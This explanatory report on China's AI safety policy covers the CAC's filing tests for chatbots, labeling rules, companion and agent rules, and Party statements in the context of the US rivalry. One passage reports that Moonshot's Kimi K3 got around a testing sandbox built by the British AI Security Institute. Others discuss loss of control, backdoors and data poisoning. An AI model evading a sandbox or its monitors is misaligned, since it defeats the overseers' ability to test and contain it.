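# China's AI safety policy and the rivalry with the United States

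## Who makes AI policy in China, and what rivalry with the United States means here

China's AI safety policy consists of laws, agency rules, technical standards, diplomatic proposals and company pledges that address the risks of artificial intelligence. These come from the Communist Party, the Chinese government and Chinese developers. The first binding rules took effect in 2022, and most of the other measures have followed since 2023. Over the same period, China and the United States have competed increasingly hard to build the most capable AI systems. This raises the question of whether rivalry has made China more visibly careful about AI, more single-minded about catching up, or both.

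On April 25, 2025, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Party. According to the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI" and to master its own high-end chips and basic software. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for new laws, early warning of risks and an emergency response system. Leaders can want both superiority and safety, and a speech commits them to little. The offices that then acted on each goal, and the legal force of their actions, are better evidence of China's policy.

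### Party, cabinet and ministries

China has two hierarchies, one of the Party and one of the government, and several of the offices that matter for AI belong to both. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, described them in detail in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. He writes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the large development plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Almost all AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies below it. Their superiors give direction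 and approval but seldom work on the detailed requirements. Sheehan warns that outsiders cannot clearly see the turf wars among these offices, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

The most important office for safety in that lower tier is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and most public AI services. According to Sheehan, it is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, instead places the CAC directly under the Party's propaganda department in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Both accounts describe a Party-centered body with a strong interest in what people read and see online. Its dominance in AI is fairly recent. In the years after the 2017 plan, the science ministry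 coordinated the work and the CAC had only a marginal part, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The CAC rose by writing binding rules, first on recommendation algorithms, then on deepfakes and generative AI. Since about 2024 it has also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

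The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, owes its role in AI policy partly to the rivalry. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese leaders saw an alarming gap with the United States, reconsidered how tightly to control their technology companies, and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The assignment was never announced and how it works remains unclear, but the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, gives the central coordinating role to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The two accounts probably describe different work, since the guide covers enforcement and Sheehan discusses the balance between control and growth. If Sheehan is right, a ministry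 responsible for economic growth gained a say over rules drafted by the CAC, a content regulator.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute under the ministry, does part of that work. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the 2017 plan, and its expert committees wrote early principles on AI ethics. Since a reorganization in 2023, MOST has served as the office of a Party commission on science. In that role it advises leaders on the long-term direction of AI and has little direct part in regulation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates AI matters.

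Lower-level bodies do much of the drafting. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center, both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalog of AI risks and countermeasures. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's acknowledgments include government-linked technical institutes, research labs, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Chinese companies therefore help shape technical guidance that may later become binding on them.

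In China's public debate on AI, company executives have a weaker voice than in the United States, and academics have a stronger one. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that professors tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Some academics have also briefed China's top leaders. The computer scientist Wen Gao led the Politburo's first study session on AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at another in April 2025. A Carnegie Endowment study (2023) traced the concepts in China's first AI regulations to academics, bureaucrats and journalists.

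### What each kind of document can compel

In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan. They call for better AI governance through laws, regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms, according to China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. These instruments differ greatly in force. The *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), published in English by China Daily, ranks laws above State Council regulations, and those regulations above ministry rules. Party decisions are outside this legal ranking, but they come first in the table below because they direct the people who write everything else.

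| Document | Who issues it | Example in AI | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee or Politburo | July 2024 call for a system to oversee AI safety | Directs officials; creates no legal duty for a company by itself |
| Law | The legislature (National People's Congress) or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Fines, closure of services, loss of licenses |
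| Administrative regulation | State Council | None devoted to AI in Legal 500's survey | Duties that carry out a law or fall within the cabinet's powers |
| Ministry rule | CAC and ministries | 2023 measures on generative AI | Filings, security assessments and labels, where higher law gives a basis |
| National standard | Standardization Administration | 2025 standard on labeling AI content | Binding if mandatory (GB); a benchmark if recommended (GB/T) |
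| Technical document | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Nothing by itself |
| Pledge | Companies, often through an industry body | Safety commitments of December 2024 | Nothing in law |

China's Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature revised in October 2025, contains both penalties and a statement of intent on AI. *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (Jiang, 2025) lists the penalties. A network operator that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or 2 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $280,000 to $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. Authorities may also shut the service down or revoke the business license. The revision added an article on AI, Article 20, but the newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that this article brought no new legal requirements.

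Ministry rules contain most of the AI-specific duties, but under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Under Article 92, either the State Council regulates matters that fall to several departments or those departments issue a joint rule. That helps explain why so many agencies sign AI rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, four agencies issued the 2025 measures on labeling AI-generated content: the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

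Recommended standards are not legally binding, but a company that ignores them may be unable to bring its chatbot to market. Legal 500 observes that regulators and companies widely use such standards to judge whether a service complies with the law. Many public AI services must also file with the CAC before launch, and China Media Project describes meeting the CAC's standards as a condition of that filing.

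Even documents with no legal force can lead to binding rules. TC260 published the first Framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the planned labeling standards were in effect by October 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents this as the CAC's chosen method. It says that after the CAC issued its 2023 rules on generative AI, it held back from new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. That overstates the restraint, since binding measures on labels took effect in September 2025 and others on AI companions in July 2026. Pledges are less likely to become law. Companies have some reason to keep them, because reputation and good relations with officials matter to a company in China,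 but outsiders cannot enforce them.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers usually distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), defines safety as whether a system harms its surroundings and security as whether threats in the surroundings harm the system. If a car's vision software misses a pedestrian in bad light, that is a safety problem. If a hacker takes control of the software, that is a security problem, which may then become a safety problem too. Zhao, a scholar at Wuhan University, argues that using one word for both causes trouble in risk reviews and technical standards, and wants Chinese engineers to use *anbao* for security.

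One clause of the new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to stronger *anquan* supervision of AI, and *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". The University of Hong Kong's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025) translates the phrase as "security supervision". *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone, has "safety supervision", and Jiang, writing for the state newspaper China Daily, chose "safety oversight". The Chinese text supports both translations, but a reader who saw "security" would expect officials to guard networks and the state against threats, while one who saw "safety" would expect them to check whether AI systems hurt people.

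The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and translators handle it differently. In CSET's translation of the Chinese *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the translator used "security" for most of the text and said so in a note. Sheehan's 2024 article uses "safety/security" wherever the context does not settle the meaning. Party leaders have long promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and for years, in Sheehan's reading, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Counting how often *anquan* appears in a document therefore reveals little about what worried its drafters.

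The word *anquan* also ties safety to the race with the United States. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party maxim, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which uses the same word for security. On that view, a country that falls behind in AI is already unsafe, whatever precautions it takes with its own models.

### The rivalry in outline

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the controls several times. In August 2024 Sheehan described Chinese leaders as acutely worried about falling further behind. The gap between the two countries' models has narrowed since then. By September 2026, Chinese models had made major advances and gained users among American companies despite the controls, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press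 report. American developers were relying on superior chips and data centers, while China pursued wide adoption of cheaper models that others can download. Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. On December 3, 2026, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia told US senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China despite the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

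China and the United States compete over international AI governance as well as chips and models. Chinese officials have repeatedly said they fear that other countries will shut China out of international bodies on AI, so a safety summit or a governance plan can be a competitive move as well as a precaution.

### Three kinds of risk

Chinese regulators have pursued harmful content longer than any other risk. It includes fraud, discrimination and material unfit for children, but also speech that the Party forbids. CAC standards from March 2025 list 31 main risks, and China Media Project found violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Its researcher then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave stock replies about the government's good work and named no programs, while Alibaba's named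 some and added praise for official policy. The sample was small, with only a few questions to three models, but the replies closely fit the published standards.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a working AI system to cause harm, for example to plan a cyberattack or learn how to make a biological weapon. Developers can train the system to refuse harmful requests, remove dangerous material from its training data or restrict who has access. These defenses are weaker for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can try to undo the safeguards on their own computers.

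Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer reliably correct or stop it. This can happen even if no user is malicious. In 2021, Wen Gao and co-authors discussed the extreme case, in which a system improves itself repeatedly until it far surpasses human abilities. They wrote that the result "will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people prepare countermeasures. Many scientists doubt that such a system is near, or possible at all. In 2024, Gao himself called human-level general AI a distant prospect.

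A government's strictness about one of these risks is poor evidence that it is concerned about another. A chatbot that never mentions a banned topic may still explain how to make a nerve agent. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. When they wrote in October 2025, the fullest official treatment of weapons misuse and loss of control was in the Framework, which is not binding. This division has since become less sharp. Legal 500 reports that ethics-review measures in force since March 2026 may require outside experts to review highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

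### Possible explanations

Observers explain China's moves in four ways, which can overlap. The first is concern, in which Party leaders and their scientific advisers have come to believe that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and want to prevent it. The second is signaling, in which Beijing uses safety documents to gain a say in international rules and to look responsible beside Washington. The third is competition. Zhang (2024) argues that even China's seemingly restrictive rules on generative AI offered the public little protection and mainly showed industry that the state wanted growth. The fourth is domestic control. On this view, which is close to China Media Project's, "AI safety" in Chinese policy means first of all that AI must not weaken the Party's hold on information.

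## Rules on algorithms, generated content and labels, 2021 to 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its binding rules are separate measures on recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots, labels and AI companions. In *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, a newspaper guide to the companion rules, Zhang Wenjia and Cai Muhan (2026) call this style of lawmaking "small, quick and nimble" (小快灵). New measures have mostly reused the procedures of older ones, and a chatbot launching in China today has to satisfy several measures at once.

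### Recommendation feeds and deepfakes

The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final provisions took effect on March 1, 2022. They cover news feeds, short videos, search results and online shopping. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, list the main duties in their overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Platforms may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonable prices. They must let users switch off personalized recommendations and offer a mode for minors that limits content and time.

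The provisions also created algorithm registration, which requires online services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to file information about their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase comes from an older internet rule and covers forums, chat groups, livestreams and most other places where people can spread views or organize. A provider describes its service and the type of algorithm, and attaches an assessment of its own risks. One of the five types in the provisions is algorithms that generate or synthesize content, so the CAC had a procedure that could cover chatbots before ChatGPT existed.

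The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 10, 2023, extended registration to software that produces text, voices, music, images or virtual people. Both the companies that run these services and those that supply the technology must register. The provisions also require labels on synthetic content and checks on users' real identities.

Officials wrote these two sets of rules because they were worried about domestic platforms, fraud and public opinion. Rivalry over advanced AI can hardly explain them, since the recommendation provisions took effect seven months before Washington's first broad controls on AI chips, and the CAC had circulated a draft of the deep synthesis provisions in January 2022. The generative AI measures of 2023 were the first rules officials drafted after ChatGPT's release, when they could see that China was behind.

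### What the 2023 draft demanded and the final text dropped

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023. Seven agencies issued the final interim measures three months later, and they took effect on August 15, 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) provide the draft in English in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The AGORA database of AI laws has the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

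| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Illegal output | Provider prevents a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider promptly stops and removes it, corrects the model and reports to regulators; no deadline for retraining |
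| Users' identity | Provider must collect real identities | No such clause |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Only services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization |
| Fines in the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in grave cases | None; officials can suspend the service |

The change on accuracy mattered most. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, and no developer in 2023 could have guaranteed accurate output, so every chatbot would have violated the draft from its first day. The other deletions changed less than they seem to, because providers still had to check users' identities under the deep synthesis provisions and officials could still impose fines under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

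The final text also exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. In Huang and colleagues' English translation, the draft applied to research and development itself. The draft's Chinese wording can also be read more narrowly, as covering developers only when they serve the public. On that reading, the exemption clarified the draft without removing a duty.

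The final text gained an article promoting Chinese chips, algorithms and software, and a promise of "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The economic planning ministry signed it directly after the CAC. All this fits Sheehan's account of how leaders reacted to ChatGPT. Officials relaxed the duties that were technically hardest to meet, but kept the bans on content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system.

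### A chatbot from filing to launch

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. Because the model is new, the startup must file with the national CAC. If the chatbot instead used another company's filed model through an API, the startup would need only a lighter registration with the provincial office.

The final text dropped the words "before using" from the draft's article on security assessments. In practice the CAC still treats filing as a condition of launch, so the procedure works much like a license. The startup applies through the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. A typical application contains a form describing the model and its training data, a report on the company's own safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

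The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 1, 2025. It builds on a technical document that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the earlier document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is only recommended, but it lists filing and registration among its uses. Its drafters included a research institute of the police ministry, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, several of which take the tests.

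An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy
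- two failures in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate content, and content too unreliable to help the user

The startup first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out these faults. It needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, and the startup decides how to spread the rest. It also writes at least 500 questions that Banyan should refuse and at least 500 that Banyan should answer. It must refresh all the questions at least once a month.

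| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Safe answers, judged by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

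Banyan could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. This limit is less lax than it sounds, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and a public chatbot has further defenses. The startup must also screen what users type, with keywords or a classifier, and suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal material. Its keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week.

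The questions that Banyan should answer are meant to stop developers from passing by making a chatbot refuse sensitive topics. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so a chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail. It has to discuss the subject within the permitted bounds, which is technically harder than refusing and more useful to the Party.

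Other requirements cover how the model is built. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, the startup must sample it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also get consent for personal information, check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve users.

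The startup runs the first round of tests itself, and regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check the results. Under Article 19 of the generative AI measures, inspectors can also ask a provider to explain its training data, labeling rules and algorithms. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Under the standard, companies should do a new in-house assessment after each important update, but those under pressure to ship may be tempted to rush it.

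Once Banyan has its filing number, the startup must show the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. Distributors also check AI filings and labels. Huawei's app store, for example, added a special review of them in 2026.

### Visible and hidden labels

Banyan's output must carry labels under the labeling measures and an accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, which both took effect on September 1, 2025. The rules distinguish two kinds of label. A visible label is a notice people can perceive, such as the words "AI-generated" on a picture or a spoken notice in an audio clip. A hidden label is a record in the file's metadata, the descriptive data that travel with a file. It marks the content as AI-generated and identifies the provider and the item.

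When someone posts Banyan's picture on a social media platform, the platform has to check the metadata for the hidden label. If it finds the label, it tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the person posting declares that AI made the picture, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. Banyan may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labeling it. Banyan must then keep a record for at least six months.

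The labelling scheme works best when people are not trying to evade it. The measures forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, but a screenshot can discard the metadata, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid adding any. Compliance has been uneven. In February 2026 internet regulators cracked down on false content circulating without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Two months later the CAC made missing labels a target of a national campaign.

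### After a breach

Suppose Banyan generates a false story about a bank collapse and users spread it. Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires the startup to promptly stop the output, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to regulators. If the startup refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. The measures refer to existing statutes for other penalties.

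The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, matters more for AI than its single article on the subject suggests. Article 20 promises supervision and commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, but it places no specific duties on startups. However, the law also sets heavy fines for letting prohibited information spread. The legislature thus increased the penalties for breaking content rules but left the ministries to set duties specific to AI.

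Most known enforcement comes in campaigns. The CAC said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. A larger campaign began in April 2026 and targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", the planting of false or malicious material in what AI systems learn from. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, removed more than 6 million items of content, acted against 26,000 accounts and took down nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second phase targeted fake news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. Xinhua's *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026) reports that by September 2 officials had removed another 5.61 million items in this phase and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps.

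The registry has also grown quickly. In 2025 the CAC completed filings for 446 generative AI services, bringing the total to 748, and local offices had registered 435 applications built on filed models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that Beijing had more than 200 of the filed models, about 30 percent. By October 31, 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 services and 955 applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

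The campaign's first phase therefore affected about six times as many products as the registry contained months later. Many of the 14,000 were probably small sites or agents built on someone else's model, and officials did not say how many had failed to file. Still, the gap suggests that many public AI products were operating outside the registration system. The official totals also count both vulgar videos and unregistered models as violations, so they are better evidence of enforcement effort than of reduced danger.

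### Companions and agents

The startup's next idea is a Banyan character that remembers users, comforts them and behaves like a friend. That brings the product under the measures on human-like interaction services, which five agencies published on April 10, 2026 and which took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. The measures apply to services that simulate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they do not offer such interaction.

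Banyan may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. It needs a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion service. It may not manipulate users' emotions or flatter them so much that their real relationships suffer. It has to show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems about to attempt suicide, it must intervene and quickly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

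Before launching the character, the startup sends a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office. It must send another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or after a major technical change. Officials review the reports on paper each year and can inspect the company if it has not done an assessment. Where no other statute sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a breach endangers life and causes harm. An order to close the service would hurt a large company far more than these fines.

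As in 2023, the final rules were softer than the draft. The CAC's draft of December 2025 barred services that simulated an elderly user's relatives. For older users, Latham & Watkins lists only guidance, warnings and prompt help in the final measures. The draft also required separate consent before a company trained its models on any record of users' conversations, but the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information. When the measures took effect, Xinhua reported that they also encourage companies to develop companions for the elderly and for child care, and support "sandbox" platforms for testing such products.

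Finally, the startup lets Banyan act for its users, booking trains and paying bills. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior, and for users to keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

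In Banyan's case, operational loss of control might mean an agent that keeps buying tickets after its user has told it to stop. That is a much smaller event than an AI system escaping human control altogether, but some abilities, such as noticing the behavior and shutting the system down, would help with both. Guidelines are weaker than ministry rules because they set out what officials expect without setting fines of their own. These guidelines also contain nothing as exact as the chatbot standard's thousand sampled questions.

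### Whether content rules count as safety rules

The case that China already has working AI safety regulation rests on the CAC's powers. It can keep a chatbot off the market until the developer has tested it, and it knows which models serve the public and who runs them. Its inspectors can ask about training data and have handled more than a thousand filings. The rules on AI companions also cover self-harm and emotional dependence, which almost anyone would call safety problems. During the 2026 campaign, regulators praised MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, so their interest in misuse goes beyond speech.

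The first objection to the rules is that their tests focus on information content and give little attention to catastrophic risks. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, find that the generative AI measures mainly address the safety and security of information content. The standard has the same priorities. Seventeen of its 31 risks concern political or social values and discrimination, and it sets the highest minimum numbers of test questions for these. No category is devoted to biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent would presumably fall under "other content prohibited by laws" or harm to health, but a developer could meet the standard without writing any questions about it. TC260's ethics guideline of May 2026, which creates no new duties, also puts national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity)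 Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

Regulators could fix part of this without a new law by adding questions about weapons to the existing bank. They would also have to raise the pass marks. A model that refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions is tolerable when the failures are insults or rumors. But if each attempt to extract a dangerous recipe had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to get it. Real attempts are not independent, and filters would stop some of them, but a 5 percent failure rate is still much less reassuring when people can try repeatedly.

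Loss of control is harder to test with the same procedure, because a question bank covers what a model says, not what it does when given tools and time. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute had built for testing it. None of the 31 risks covers that behavior. Detecting it requires experiments in which a model can run code and attempt long tasks, and such frontier tests remain largely voluntary in China.

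The CAC's system is therefore real safety regulation for harms from the text and images that chatbots produce. For catastrophic risks, it provides offices, legal powers and a practice of testing models before launch, but so far few of the necessary tests. These assets are useful despite the system's political purpose, because a regulator that learned to inspect models for subversion can learn to inspect them for other things. But the CAC has spent years building expertise in content, and testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires biologists and access to dangerous knowledge.

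The exemption for research leaves a larger gap. Under the generative AI measures, a Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it internally to write code or run experiments without filing anything. The measures also do not clearly cover a company that only posts a model's weights for others to download, since they regulate services that generate content for the public. The ethics-review measures of March 2026 partly fill the gap by requiring ethics committees in organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks, and expert review for some high-risk projects. Most of this review still takes place inside the organization that wants to build the system.

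## AI safety in the Party leadership's statements, 2023 to early 2026

The agencies behind these rules take their direction from Party leaders, who speak about AI in far more general terms. One phrase in a Party decision can give a ministry grounds to start work on a problem, so Chinese officials and foreign analysts watch closely for changes in wording. In October 2023 the leadership proposed principles to other countries, and by early 2025 it was also listing AI among the dangers its own officials must prepare for.

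| Date | Occasion | Main audience | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign | 始终处于人类控制之下, "always remains under human control" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Foreign | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (English text) |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Domestic | 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
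| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos | Foreign | 灰犀牛, "gray rhino" |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Domestic | 人工智能安全, "AI safety", in a list of risks to monitor |
| February 2025 | Politburo session on public safety | Domestic | 事前预防, "preemptive prevention" |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | Domestic | 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应, "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
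| January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | Domestic | 技术失控, "loss of control of technology" |

### Proposals to foreign governments in 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He did so while opening the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries in China's overseas investment program. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips a day earlier.

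The ministry's full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), combines safety proposals with complaints about American policy. It recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and asks developers to make them easier to explain and keep them under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. These phrases clearly refer to Washington's work with its allies and to the chip controls. On sovereignty, China objects to anyone using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems".

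The initiative commits the Chinese state to very little. Almost every proposal is worded with "should", and the duty to keep AI under human control falls on developers. China supports "discussions" at the United Nations about an international institution for AI but does not propose what powers it would have.

After Xi presented the initiative to foreign leaders, China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations (2023) sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023*. At a meeting of the standards committee TC260 in early November, Gao Lin, who headed a bureau of the CAC, proposed also using the initiative as a guiding framework for new Chinese standards, SESEC reported.

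In the same week, on November 1 and 2, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the summit's declaration, along with the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. This language was stronger than that of Xi's initiative, which refers to "unpredictable risks" but never describes a catastrophe. However, because negotiators from many countries wrote the declaration, it is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believed. It created no legal duties and did not define how dangerous a model must be before a government should act.

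Bletchley had more effect on the debate inside China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that senior Chinese figures' attendance at the summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject, though one that ranked below economic growth. Several of those who attended later founded China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

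### The Third Plenum sentence

The Party's Central Committee holds several full meetings, or plenums, in each five-year term, and the third has traditionally announced major economic reforms. The third plenum in July 2024 produced a decision with 300 reform measures, which the Party wants to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Only half a sentence of the decision concerns AI safety. In the official English text, the Party promises to strengthen the cybersecurity system and set up oversight of AI safety.

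The sentence comes at the end of item 51, in the decision's part on national security. Item 51 deals with public security, including disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological risks. The drafters therefore grouped AI with things that can injure large numbers of people. They put the management of online public opinion in item 40, in the part on culture, along with a promise of better mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI. This separation is some evidence that leaders saw a safety problem in AI beyond forbidden content, but it is not proof, because national security in China includes the security of the Party's rule.

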